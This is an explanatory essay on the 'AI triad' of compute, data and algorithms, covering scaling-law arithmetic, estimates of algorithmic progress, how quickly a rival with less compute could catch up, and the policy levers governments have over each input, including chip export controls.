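# The AI triad: compute, data and algorithms as a framework for national AI strategy

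## What is the AI triad, and where did it come from?

The AI triad is a name for the three inputs to machine learning: computing power, data and algorithms. Ben Buchanan, a scholar of cybersecurity and statecraft, coined it in August 2020 in *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). He wanted national security policymakers, most of whom have no technical training, to understand the technology and what each input meant for policy. Computer scientists had already used the same three-part division for years, and a White House report had used it in 2016.

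### How a model is made

Machine learning is a way of getting a computer to do a task without writing out the rules for it. *Machine Learning for Policymakers* (Buchanan and Miller, 2017) explains this with a spam filter. A programmer can write a rule that marks as spam every email with "cheap imported drugs" in the subject line, but the rule will miss an email that says "discounted imported drugs". With machine learning, the programmer instead supplies many emails that people have sorted into spam and not spam, and the computer searches for patterns that separate the two.

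A model stores those patterns as numbers. It is a mathematical rule with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Buchanan and Miller compare it to a box with thousands of knobs, a comparison that also appears in the 2016 White House report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. During training, the computer turns the knobs. It starts from more or less arbitrary settings, runs the sorted emails through the model, measures the error, adjusts the parameters to reduce it, and repeats until the error stops falling. Developers hold back some of the emails to test the model, because a model that only works on emails it has already seen is useless.

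Inference means running the trained model. When a new email arrives, the model computes whether it looks like spam, and its parameters don't change. Training and inference can need quite different hardware. *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Hwang, 2018) gives the example of a vision system on a mobile device. Energy consumption may matter a great deal when the system runs on a battery, but hardly at all while its developers are training it in a data center.

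Compute means both the calculations used to train or run a model and the chips that perform them. The calculations are counted in FLOPs, each of which is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. The graphics card in a gaming PC is an everyday example of compute. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton used two such cards to train AlexNet, an image-recognition model, in under a week. AlexNet was the first neural network (a model built from layers of simple connected units) to enter the field's main image-recognition contest, and the first entry of any kind with an error rate below 25 percent. Much of the current AI boom dates from that result.

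Data are the examples a model learns from. The Executive Office of the President gives the case of an online service that uses a model to detect fraudulent log-ins. The service needs a record of past attempts, each labeled in hindsight as honest or fraudulent. Labels are often the most expensive part of the data to produce.

Algorithms are the procedures that determine how a model is laid out and how training adjusts it. If each email is a dot on a sheet of paper, with spam in one color and the rest in another, the task is to draw the line that best separates the colors. There are many procedures for drawing that line. Buchanan and Miller show ten of them applied to the same set of dots, and each divides the sheet differently.

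"Algorithm" is the least precise of the three terms. In the CSET paper, Buchanan describes the language model GPT-3 as an algorithm with about 175 billion learned parameters, which combines the trained model with the method that produced it. This shorthand is harmless for an engineer but less so for a government, because a published method can't be made secret again, while a company can keep trained parameters secret.

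### Buchanan's thirteen words

Buchanan summarized the idea in one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." He wrote in the CSET paper that those 13 words hold everything a policymaker has to know about the technology. This claim is best read as salesmanship, since the rest of the paper covers other things a policymaker has to know. But it reflected his serious concern that officials who do not understand AI will leave technologists to set its direction and will miss its weaknesses, such as its opacity and its potential for hidden bias.

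The sentence covers only machine learning. Buchanan contrasted machine learning with the older approach of expert systems, in which programmers interview human experts and write their knowledge into code. His example was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He wrote that it relied heavily on what grandmasters had supplied in advance.

The example is slightly awkward. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay by a leading machine learning researcher, draws the opposite moral from the same match. In Sutton's account, the winning methods relied on "massive, deep search" with special hardware, to the dismay of researchers who had spent years trying to build in a human understanding of chess. The two accounts are compatible, since grandmasters can supply knowledge to a machine that then searches enormous numbers of positions. But Deep Blue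 had plenty of computing power and a good algorithm. It mainly lacked learning from data, and this is the main difference between it and the systems Buchanan had in mind.

Buchanan thought the relative importance of the three inputs would shift as the technology changed, and that nations would compete in all of them. His companion article in Foreign Affairs that same month, *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, was much less even-handed. He wrote that policymakers already gave data and algorithms an enormous amount of attention, and that China did well in both. He argued that compute was neglected and treated as a boring commodity, even though it was "a powerful point of leverage between nations". So from the start the triad was both a balanced framework for thinking about AI and a case for focusing on chips. Buchanan brought both to the White House when he went to work there in 2021.

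### Earlier versions

The 2016 White House report described all three parts of the AI triad four years before the framework had that name. It dated the current wave of progress from about 2010 and attributed it to three factors that built on one another. Big data from commerce, social media, science and government supplied the raw material for better algorithms, which in turn depended on more powerful computers. As evidence, the report cited a popular image-recognition challenge in which the best AI error rate fell from 26 percent in 2011 to 3.5 percent in 2015, compared with about 5 percent for people.

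Buchanan himself had a version in 2017, when he and Taylor Miller, then a medical student, credited the successes of machine learning to "innovative algorithms, powerful computers, and rich data". They gave data one section on its importance and another on its availability, and they recommended that governments encourage the sharing of useful data. They gave compute no section. Three years later the list was the same, but the emphasis had moved to compute.

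Two works from 2018 may help explain the move, or at least show that others were making it. One is "AI and Compute" (now titled *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*), a post by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, who were then at the AI laboratory OpenAI. It opens with the claim that three factors drive the advance of AI: algorithmic innovation, data, and the compute available for training. The post then concentrates on compute because it can be counted, while the other two are hard to track.

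AlexNet shows how the counting works. The training set held 1.2 million images, and the computer went through it 90 times. Each image took about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps, each step counts as two operations, and a factor of three covers the extra work of adjusting the parameters:

1,200,000 × 90 × 750,000,000 × 2 × 3 ≈ 5 × 10^17 FLOP

The other method uses the hardware's speed and running time. Two graphics cards, each capable of 1.58 trillion operations a second, ran for about five and a half days at an assumed third of their full speed, which also comes to about 5 × 10^17 operations. No one can make a similar calculation for "algorithmic innovation". Amodei and Hernandez estimated the compute used to train well-known systems over the years and found that the amount used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, compared with roughly every two years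 before then.

There is a danger of overrating an input because it is easy to measure, and Amodei and Hernandez seem to have been aware of this. OpenAI's list of results includes several important ones that needed very little compute. One is the transformer, introduced in a 2017 paper and now the design behind nearly all language models. It took only about fifteen times as much compute as AlexNet had five years earlier, while another translation system on the list took more than ten thousand times as much as AlexNet.

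Tim Hwang, then a research affiliate at the MIT Media Lab, examined the politics of compute. He criticized the 2016 White House report for mentioning computing power only in passing, as a quantity that had increased. Hwang wanted readers to ask who designs the chips, where factories make them, and who can get hold of them. He also pointed out that the inputs are less separate than a list suggests, because compute can sometimes stand in for data. AlphaZero, a system from Google's DeepMind laboratory, reached champion level at Go, chess and shogi without studying any human games. Instead, it used computing power to generate its own examples by playing against itself. This works where a computer can simulate the task faithfully, as it can with a board game, but much less well for something like group social behavior, where nobody understands the underlying forces well enough to simulate them.

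Sutton's 2019 essay is often cited alongside these, though it contains no triad. Sutton contrasts two ways of doing research: building human knowledge into a system, and using general methods (search and learning) that keep improving as computation gets cheaper. He argues that in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, building in knowledge helped for a while, but general methods eventually worked better. On this view algorithms still matter a great deal, but the ones worth having are those that can use more compute. His evidence is a handful of histories he picked himself, without any measurement, so it falls well short of proof. The essay has still been very influential, and later events have mostly supported it.

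In *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018), Jeffrey Ding, then at Oxford, used four drivers rather than three: hardware, data, research and algorithm development, and the commercial AI ecosystem (companies and the investment behind them). He scored countries on all four, using proxy measures for each country's share of the world total. China scored 17 out of 100 and the United States 33, with China behind on everything except access to data. Many people at the time thought that China's data would outweigh its weaknesses elsewhere, but Ding calculated that data would have to count for over four times as much as each of the other drivers for the two countries to draw level.

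Ding calls the index a first-cut estimate, and the exact scores deserve little weight. But it still usefully shows how much an assessment depends on the importance given to each component, which a bare list doesn't specify. Researchers have not since settled how much each one counts. Musser, Gelles and colleagues (2023), also at CSET, list talented researchers alongside algorithms, datasets and hardware, and note that people often debate the relative importance of the four.

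### Three claims under one name

People who invoke the triad may be making any of three claims, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing.

One way to read the AI triad is as a description of how a model is made. Every machine learning system needs chips to run on, examples to learn from and a procedure for learning. This is true almost by definition, but it is a weak claim because it doesn't identify which of the three is limiting progress.

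Another is an account of what drives progress: AI gets better because the inputs grow and improve. Time magazine has written that progress in AI capabilities is "predictably driven by progress in three inputs". Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) credits much of the recent improvement simply to making existing systems bigger. Unlike the recipe, this claim could have turned out false. AI might have stalled until somebody had a deep insight into human thought, as many researchers long expected. Buchanan seems to have seen it this way too. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* in late 2025, he described the central role of computing power as a hypothesis that he had held when he arrived at the White House and that events had since borne out.

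The last claim is that a government should build its AI strategy around the three inputs and look for ways to act on each. This does not follow from either the recipe or the account of progress. The record before 2020 illustrates this fairly well, since people who agreed on the inputs recommended quite different policies. Buchanan and Miller wanted more sharing of data. Amodei and Hernandez, having shown that compute was growing very rapidly, suggested more public funding for academic research because universities could no longer afford to keep up. Hwang raised export controls, support for domestic chipmaking and new industry standards.

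A lever is a policy tool that changes how much of an input a country, its firms or its rivals can obtain. For example, a research grant increases supply at home, and a ban on sales reduces it abroad. *AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung and colleagues, 2021) reviews ten levers that the US government already has in law, from research funding to secrecy orders on patents. An export control is a lever that legally limits sending particular goods, software or knowledge out of the country. Export controls are much older than the triad, and Ding mentions that the US government had already barred Intel from selling its high-powered Xeon chips to China some years before Buchanan's paper. A chokepoint is a stage in a supply chain held by so few suppliers that they can cut others off. Without a chokepoint, an export control mostly leads customers to buy from another supplier.

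Even if compute drives progress, withholding chips to slow a rival makes sense only if several other conditions hold. The rival must be unable to make the chips, buy them elsewhere, or make up the shortfall with better algorithms or more data. Hwang's examples of substitution suggest that whether a rival can make up the shortfall depends on the task. Officials must also be able to detect smuggling, and the damage to the rival must be worth the damage at home. Fischer and colleagues warn that broad export controls could hurt American technology companies in foreign markets and shut foreign students and researchers out of some university projects.

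Hwang was unusual in stating some of these premises openly, two years before Buchanan's paper. He argued that hardware is a better point of control than software or data because its production is more centralized, easier to monitor and less able to escape regulation. But he doubted that this advantage would last, because new methods might need less computing power if they could learn from far fewer examples or apply what they had learned in one field to another. He added that worry about access to chips could push researchers to develop such methods faster.

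## How do the three inputs combine to make AI more capable?

How the three inputs combine determines whether a country can make up for missing chips with better methods or more data. For language models, which learn to predict text, researchers can answer much of this question with a formula that requires no math harder than multiplication and powers.

### Compute, parameters and tokens

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. The compute needed to train one is roughly

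C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model reads. The 6 is the same 2 × 3 as in the AlexNet calculation, with one multiply-and-add step per parameter for each token.

GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, had 175 billion parameters and read about 300 billion tokens in training:

6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP

In the CSET paper, Buchanan used GPT-3 to show how the three inputs combine, and wrote that the computers performed "quadrillions of calculations". That is true but greatly understates the total, which is about 300 million quadrillion.

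The amount of compute used in training depends partly on the other two inputs. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, list what determines it: the model's architecture and size, the volume and quality of the data, how many times the developer reuses the data, and the training algorithm. A developer with a fixed supply of chips still has to decide how to use them, and some ways work better than others.

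### The scaling law

At each step of training, the model gives a probability to every token that might come next. The loss measures the model's error as the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of zero would mean perfect prediction, and a loss of 2 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 14 percent.

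A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of data it is trained on. The best-known version is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss.
- E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data. Text is partly unpredictable, and no model can know whether the next word will be "big" or "large".
- A/N^α is the penalty for having too few parameters. It shrinks as N grows.
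- B/D^β is the penalty for having read too little text. It shrinks as D grows.

A, B, α and β are constants that researchers find by training many models and fitting the curve. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind did this with over 400 models and got

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The small exponents mean steeply diminishing returns. Halving the penalty for limited size takes nearly 8 times as many parameters, and halving the penalty for limited data takes about 12 times as much text. Compute matters because it limits N × D, although it doesn't appear in the formula.

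The formula is a curve fitted to experiments, and it predicts loss rather than abilities such as writing a working program. Its constants hold only for one way of building models and one kind of text. A better architecture or cleaner text changes the constants, which is how algorithms and data quality affect the formula's predictions.

### GPT-3 was too big

GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. This matched the best advice of the time, a 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, which recommended putting most of any extra compute into larger models rather than more text. Hoffmann and colleagues found instead that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter.

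With D = 20N, training compute is 6 × N × 20N = 120N². Setting this equal to GPT-3's compute gives

N = √(3.15 × 10^23 / 120) ≈ 51 billion parameters
D = 20 × 51 billion ≈ 1 trillion tokens

Hoffmann's constants then give a predicted loss for each design:

| | GPT-3 | Same compute, later rule |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion | 51 billion |
| Tokens | 300 billion | 1.02 trillion |
| Training compute | 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP | 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP |
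| Penalty for size | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Penalty for too little text | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Predicted loss | 2.00 | 1.96 |

A developer who kept GPT-3's proportions would have needed a bit over two and a half times the compute to get even this difference of 0.04. A 2024 refit of the same experiments by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues produced somewhat different constants, which put the factor nearer 1.6. The smaller model also takes less than a third as much compute to run, since the compute needed for each token it produces depends on the number of parameters.

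Hoffmann's finding about training methods changed the value of the other inputs without requiring a better chip. Text became more valuable because a developer now needed over three times as much of it to make full use of the same chips. A developer with only 300 billion tokens didn't have enough text to apply the finding.

The mistake was also easy to make. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) summarizes later work that traced it to the small size of the 2020 experiments and to technical choices about which parameters to count and how to start each training run. At the sizes Kaplan's team had tested, the two rules perform about equally well. Their results differ clearly only in much larger models, which are very expensive to test.

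### Substitutes or complements?

Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other, and complements if each is of little use without the other. Under the scaling law, parameters and text are a bit of both. A model with 20 billion parameters could match GPT-3's predicted loss if trained on about 900 billion tokens, and would need only a third of the compute. But a model with one billion parameters could never match it with any amount of text, because its penalty for size alone exceeds GPT-3's penalties for size and text combined. Adding parameters has a limit too. With infinitely many parameters and the same 300 billion tokens, GPT-3 would have had a predicted loss of 1.94, hardly better than the 1.96 it could have reached by dividing the same compute differently between parameters and text.

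Researchers usually account for algorithms by measuring effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a new method reaches the old result with half the operations, its efficiency is 2, and a run of 10^23 FLOP counts as 2 × 10^23. This unit is convenient, but it assumes that compute and algorithms combine by simple multiplication. Under that assumption, doubling algorithmic efficiency is always exactly as good as doubling the chips, and a country short of chips can in principle make up the whole shortfall with better algorithms.

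*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) sets the simple product beside an extreme alternative:

- capability = algorithms × compute
- capability = min(algorithms, compute) × compute

where "min" means the smaller of the two. Take a laboratory with algorithms at 5 and compute at 10, in arbitrary units. Both equations give 50. If its researchers double the algorithms to 10, both give 100. If they double them again to 20, the first equation gives 200 and the second is stuck at 100 until the laboratory gets more chips. In the first world, chip shortages are an inconvenience for good researchers. In the second, they make good research worthless beyond a certain point.

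Researchers can't observe the quality of algorithms directly, so they infer it from the improvement in capability that extra compute doesn't explain. Economists estimate productivity the same way, as the growth left over after counting labor and capital. Both estimates therefore include the effects of anything the analyst failed to count.

### A rival with a tenth of the compute

Effective compute does make it easy to work out how long a chip shortage might hold a rival back. Suppose that two countries have equally good methods and one has a tenth of the other's compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. If that continues, the rival's effective compute doubles every eight months even if it never gets another chip. Making up a factor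 of ten takes log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 doublings, and

3.3 × 8 ≈ 27 months

So the rival reaches today's frontier in a little over two years, though this estimate is quite uncertain. Ho and colleagues estimated the halving time at about 5 to 14 months, which implies a delay of 17 to 47 months.

The leader benefits from the same better methods, so after 27 months it is still ten times ahead even if it buys no new chips. If it also expands its compute 4.1-fold a year, the historical rate for notable models that Gundlach and colleagues use, it will have about 23 times as much physical compute as it started with. A rival with no new chips will then be some 230 times behind. If the rival expands at the same rate as the leader, it will reach today's frontier in about 11 months but remain ten times behind.

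The value of a tenfold gap in compute therefore depends on the government's goal. A government that wants to keep a rival from ever having some dangerous capability can only delay it by a couple of years, but one that wants to stay ahead can keep its lead for as long as the difference in compute lasts.

This calculation assumes that methods reach both countries at the same time and work equally well in both. Following may also be easier than leading, since a follower knows the capability is possible and can often copy how it was achieved. The LessWrong post *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* estimates that the compute needed for an already existing capability falls 60-fold per year. At that rate the rival needs only seven months. The estimate is fragile because the data leave out proprietary models with unknown compute, and some of the steepest trends start from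 Grok 3, which used a very large amount of compute. The author replies that the median is robust to such outliers and that other groups of models also have steep trends.

Some other evidence suggests that developers behind the frontier can catch up quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1 within months while using less training compute. These comparisons probably overstate how far followers have caught up, because matching a frontier model's score on a public test is easier than matching the rest of its abilities.

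### Dividing the credit

The first well-known attempt to measure algorithmic progress came from the team that had counted compute. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. They thought this figure might be far too low because it only counts savings on a task that AlexNet could already do. When a new method makes something possible for the first time, older methods might have needed an astronomical amount of compute to do it, and ordinary comparisons don't capture that saving.

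Ho and colleagues then did the same for language models. They fitted a scaling law to hundreds of published models from 2012 to 2023, allowing efficiency to improve from year to year. Efficiency rose about 22,000-fold, while the compute used in training runs rose about ten-million-fold over roughly the same period. Compute therefore contributed seven factors of ten and algorithms a little over four.

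Their model treats an improvement in algorithms as equally useful at every scale. They tested versions in which the exponents of the scaling law also changed over time, so that newer methods could have a bigger advantage in larger training runs. This effect appeared to be very small in the data, so they left it out of the main results.

Gundlach and colleagues, mostly at MIT, tested that assumption with experiments and found little support for it. They started from a small modern transformer and swapped one component at a time for its older equivalent, measuring how much more compute the model needed. Most of the newer components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all the changes they tested, including the move to the transformer itself, reduced it by a factor of 7.9 at small scale, less than the 21.7 expected from multiplying the separate gains. Even with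 generous allowances for what they hadn't tested, they could not account for a factor of 100, let alone 22,000.

They then trained models of several sizes, comparing transformers with the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token after another. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extended to the compute of 2023 (about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP), the trend gives an advantage of 352 times. The move from Kaplan's rule to Hoffmann's adds a factor of 3.7, and everything else they counted adds 2.6:

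352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

Their own total, before rounding, is 3,360. Measured in logarithms, 88 percent of it comes from the two changes that help more at larger scale. A developer limited to 10^16 FLOP would have gained only about 20-fold from all this research, less than from a decade of better chips.

This striking result depends on a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, about one six-thousandth as many as GPT-3, so a small error in the slope becomes a large error at 2023 scale. The factor of 6.5 between 3,360 and 22,000 is also unexplained, though data selection is one possible explanation. Still, the finding that the transformer's lead widens with compute comes from direct comparison rather than extrapolation, and it is hard to reconcile with a single multiplier for algorithms.

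This finding also affects how easily a rival can catch up. A rival with a tenth of the compute can adopt every published method and still get less out of them than the leader does, though how much less is unclear. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* offers another reading of the finding, which is that researchers may have developed methods suited to large scale because they were working with more and more compute. Researchers short of chips might look for methods that work well at small scale, and might find some.

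### Some of the "algorithms" are data

Ho's residual also includes improvements in data quality. D in the scaling law is the number of tokens, so a token of spam counts the same as a token from a physics textbook, but developers have never treated them as equal. According to Buchanan's CSET paper, OpenAI's engineers started with almost a trillion words for GPT-3 and kept only about 540 gigabytes of text after filtering.

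Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the gains from better data and better models separately. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published recipe for building a model and one public collection of text, then trained models on the combinations, so that a 2019 model could learn from 2025 text and vice versa. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With 10^19 FLOP of training compute, better data was worth a factor of 12 and better models a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent.

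So at this scale, most of what people call algorithmic progress came from better text. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) had argued this a year earlier on less rigorous evidence. For example, the data-labeling companies Scale AI and Surge AI were each making roughly $1 billion in revenue, mostly from AI laboratories as far as the author could tell.

Patel and Han warn against concluding that model research hardly mattered. They think its main contribution was making larger runs possible. As models grow, training tends to fail because the adjustments to the parameters explode or vanish, memory runs out, and computation becomes impossibly slow. Much model research removes these obstacles, but the benefit doesn't show up in experiments at 10^19 FLOP because the problems don't arise at that size. They also suspect that careful selection of text helps small models most, since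 large ones can learn from almost any text. GPT-3 used about 30,000 times as much compute as their largest runs, so it would be unwise to apply the 12 and the 3.7 to frontier models.

Filtering text is a method that produces a dataset. If a company trains a classifier to pick out the most useful web pages, a government using the triad could reasonably count the result as data or as algorithms, and its choice affects how important each input appears.

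### Why falling prices are a poor measure of algorithms

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary for the research group Epoch AI, reports that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. This is the most quoted number of 2026, and it is larger than any of the main estimates so far. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and gives the same trend as a fall of about 47 percent every quarter. For example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a PhD-level science exam in January 2025 for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

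This measures what a user pays to run a model, which depends on more than algorithms. Chips also get cheaper. Roodman and Bye estimate that the price of AI falls six times as fast as the price of compute. If that compares rates of decline, compute gets about 1.5 times cheaper each year, and removing that effect leaves a factor of 8 or 9. Competition also squeezes profit margins, so a company may cut its price without having cut its costs. Developers can also spend more on training to get a small model that is cheap to run, as in the GPT-3 example, so part of what users save is money the developer has already spent.

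Such estimates can vary widely. An earlier study, *The Price of Progress* (2025), cites annual falls ranging from 3.23-fold on one mathematics benchmark to 24.5-fold on another, and from 10-fold to 1,000-fold in work that compared different levels of performance. To try to isolate the effect of algorithms, the study looked only at open models, which many companies can offer at close to cost, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. This left a gain of around 3-fold a year.

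That is very close to Ho's rate of 2.8-fold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a LessWrong post from February 2026, lists both alongside a guess of about 4-fold by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The agreement between the two measured rates is less reassuring than it looks, because Ho and colleagues measured the compute needed for training, while *The Price of Progress* measured the cost of running a finished model, and there is no particular reason for these to fall at the same speed.

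### The jump of 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), in which its chief scientist argued that the best way to follow progress is to track how well models predict text after pretraining, the long first stage of training. He also released OpenAI's own record. Perplexity is another way of writing the loss, L, as e raised to the power L.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, compares the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Under a scaling law, steady growth in parameters and data should instead bring smaller improvements each year. If a developer multiplies both by the same factor each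 year, the loss penalties for limited parameters and limited data each shrink by a constant fraction of what is left.

The curve plots loss against release date, so it can't by itself show whether compute, data or algorithms caused the change. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) suggests a fairly mundane explanation, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then caught up. A model released around March 2026 combined two years of accumulated research, according to OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and the company quickly followed it with a series of larger runs on chips it already had. gw doesn't claim to know that this is right, but treats it as the default explanation unless someone offers a better one.

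This explanation fits the earlier part of the curve well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 scored hardly better on this measure than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released nearly three years earlier. After a long flat stretch, even ordinary progress would look like a sharp turn if it arrived all at once. Mowshowitz also reports doubts about the measurement, including the small amount of test data and a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens, but he thinks the curve's whole shape is unlikely to be an artifact. If gw is right, much of the jump came from saved-up methods and unused compute arriving together, and it would make little sense to ask which of them caused it.

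Pretraining loss also misses much of what a model can do. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's and noted that loss doesn't depend on this second stage. Jared Kaplan, whose 2020 scaling law made GPT-3 look well proportioned, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of general capability, largely because of reinforcement learning.

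Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much this matters in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Among models with the same pretraining loss, capability rose 52 percent as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a range of 35 to 75 percent. So about half of recent progress in these models does not show up in pretraining loss. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' models.

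Some of the gain from reinforcement learning depends on using more compute at inference, because models trained this way reason at length before they answer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to such models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, but with substantially higher inference costs. A study that counts only training compute will attribute the whole gain to algorithms.

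### Can anyone measure algorithms separately from compute?

AI companies could measure the gains from better methods more accurately than outsiders can, because they can rerun their own old methods. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to illustrate how companies probably calculate these gains. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. It works out that its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, and reports a gain of 3.3 times. But part of that gain exists only because the new methods had more compute. To remove that part, the company should run the 2026 methods on the 2025 compute budget. If the old methods would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match the resulting model, the gain from methods alone is 2.5 times.

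Davidson wants the corrected number because he wants to know whether AI systems that do research could keep improving themselves on a fixed stock of chips. He thinks the correction is small for companies that measure every few months, since their compute doesn't grow much between measurements. That seems right for a single interval, but over a decade in which compute grows ten-million-fold, the correction can make up most of the estimate, as it does in Gundlach's results.

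The choice of baseline matters just as much, because different baselines can give different but correct growth rates for the same models. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers, which activate only part of the model for each token. The efficiency of these models grows about 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs, but the growth rate is zero relative to ordinary transformers because they are always twice as efficient as those.

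In a separate piece, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach holds data and model size fixed and estimates progress of only about 1.6-fold a year. The table converts this and the other annual rates into the time a rival would need to make up a tenfold shortage of compute, on the simple assumption that effective compute is a product. For Patel and Han, it multiplies their two gains and spreads the result over six years.

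| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Months to make up a factor of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Methods only, with data and model size fixed | 1.6× | 59 |
| Patel and Han | Models and data, in small runs | 1.9× | 44 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Mostly model design, at the growing scale of notable models | 2.1× | 37 |
| Ho and colleagues | Everything that compute doesn't explain | 2.8× | 27 |
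| *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* | Reaching capabilities that already exist | 60× | 7 |

The estimates range from seven months to nearly five years. Some of the spread is ordinary uncertainty, but most of it arises because the studies measure different things under the name "algorithmic progress".

Researchers can measure how much better one algorithm is than another by holding the data, the test and the amount of compute fixed. But they can't give algorithms a single efficiency number that holds at every scale, because the gain from the most important methods depends on how much compute the developer has. For a country with a tenth of its rival's chips, the useful comparison is between old and new methods at that smaller scale. Davidson has asked AI companies to publish this kind of data.

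## Which of the three inputs can a government control?

A government has many ways to increase its own supply of algorithms, data and compute, but far fewer ways to keep them from a rival. Most of the practical ones apply to compute, which is a large part of the case for focusing on chips, whether or not compute matters most.

### What follows if one input matters most

In the CSET paper, Buchanan's advice depends on which input matters most. If algorithms matter most, a government needs the people who invent them, so it should look to its visa rules, its universities and its ability to retain researchers. A blog post that borrows the paper's title, *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security*, covers the other two cases. If data matter most, the state has an unusual role because it holds medical records, satellite images and intelligence archives that companies can't easily replace.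 It also has to deal with the biases in those records before models learn them. If compute matters most, the government's focus shifts to the few companies that make advanced chips and to whether universities can afford to use those chips.

This advice is reasonable but hard to apply, because nobody has a reliable figure for how much each input contributes. A rich country can also put off the choice by issuing visas, opening its archives and subsidizing chip factories all in the same year. Choices are harder when a policy is meant to hold a rival back, because such policies usually do some harm at home.

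Fischer and colleagues list the possible motives for each of their ten levers. Governments fund research mainly to strengthen their own industry, and they restrict exports and foreign investment to weaken a rival or keep information from it. Visas can serve either purpose. Turning away a Chinese graduate student might stop a secret from leaving the country, but it might also deprive an American laboratory of a good researcher. Admitting a student who then stays also leaves China with one fewer researcher.

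The main levers, sorted by input, are:

| Input | To build it up at home | To keep it from a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Research grants, education, easier visas for researchers | Stricter visa checks, secrecy orders on patents, screening of papers before publication |
| Data | Opening government records, trade deals for foreign data | Export controls on militarily sensitive datasets |
| Compute | Subsidies for chip factories, computing time for universities | Export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, blocking the purchase of chip companies |

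A government has only weak means of keeping algorithms from a rival. Secrecy orders cover only patent applications, and AI researchers usually put their results online almost immediately. Screening research before publication would probably be voluntary, and Fischer and colleagues expect few researchers to take part unless the dangers become much more obvious. The most drastic option would be to copy the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about producing nuclear weapons secret from the moment it exists. Many legal experts would consider such a law for AI unconstitutional.

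A government need not treat the three inputs alike. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) points out that a person can support controls on chips and oppose controls on software.

### Is data the new oil?

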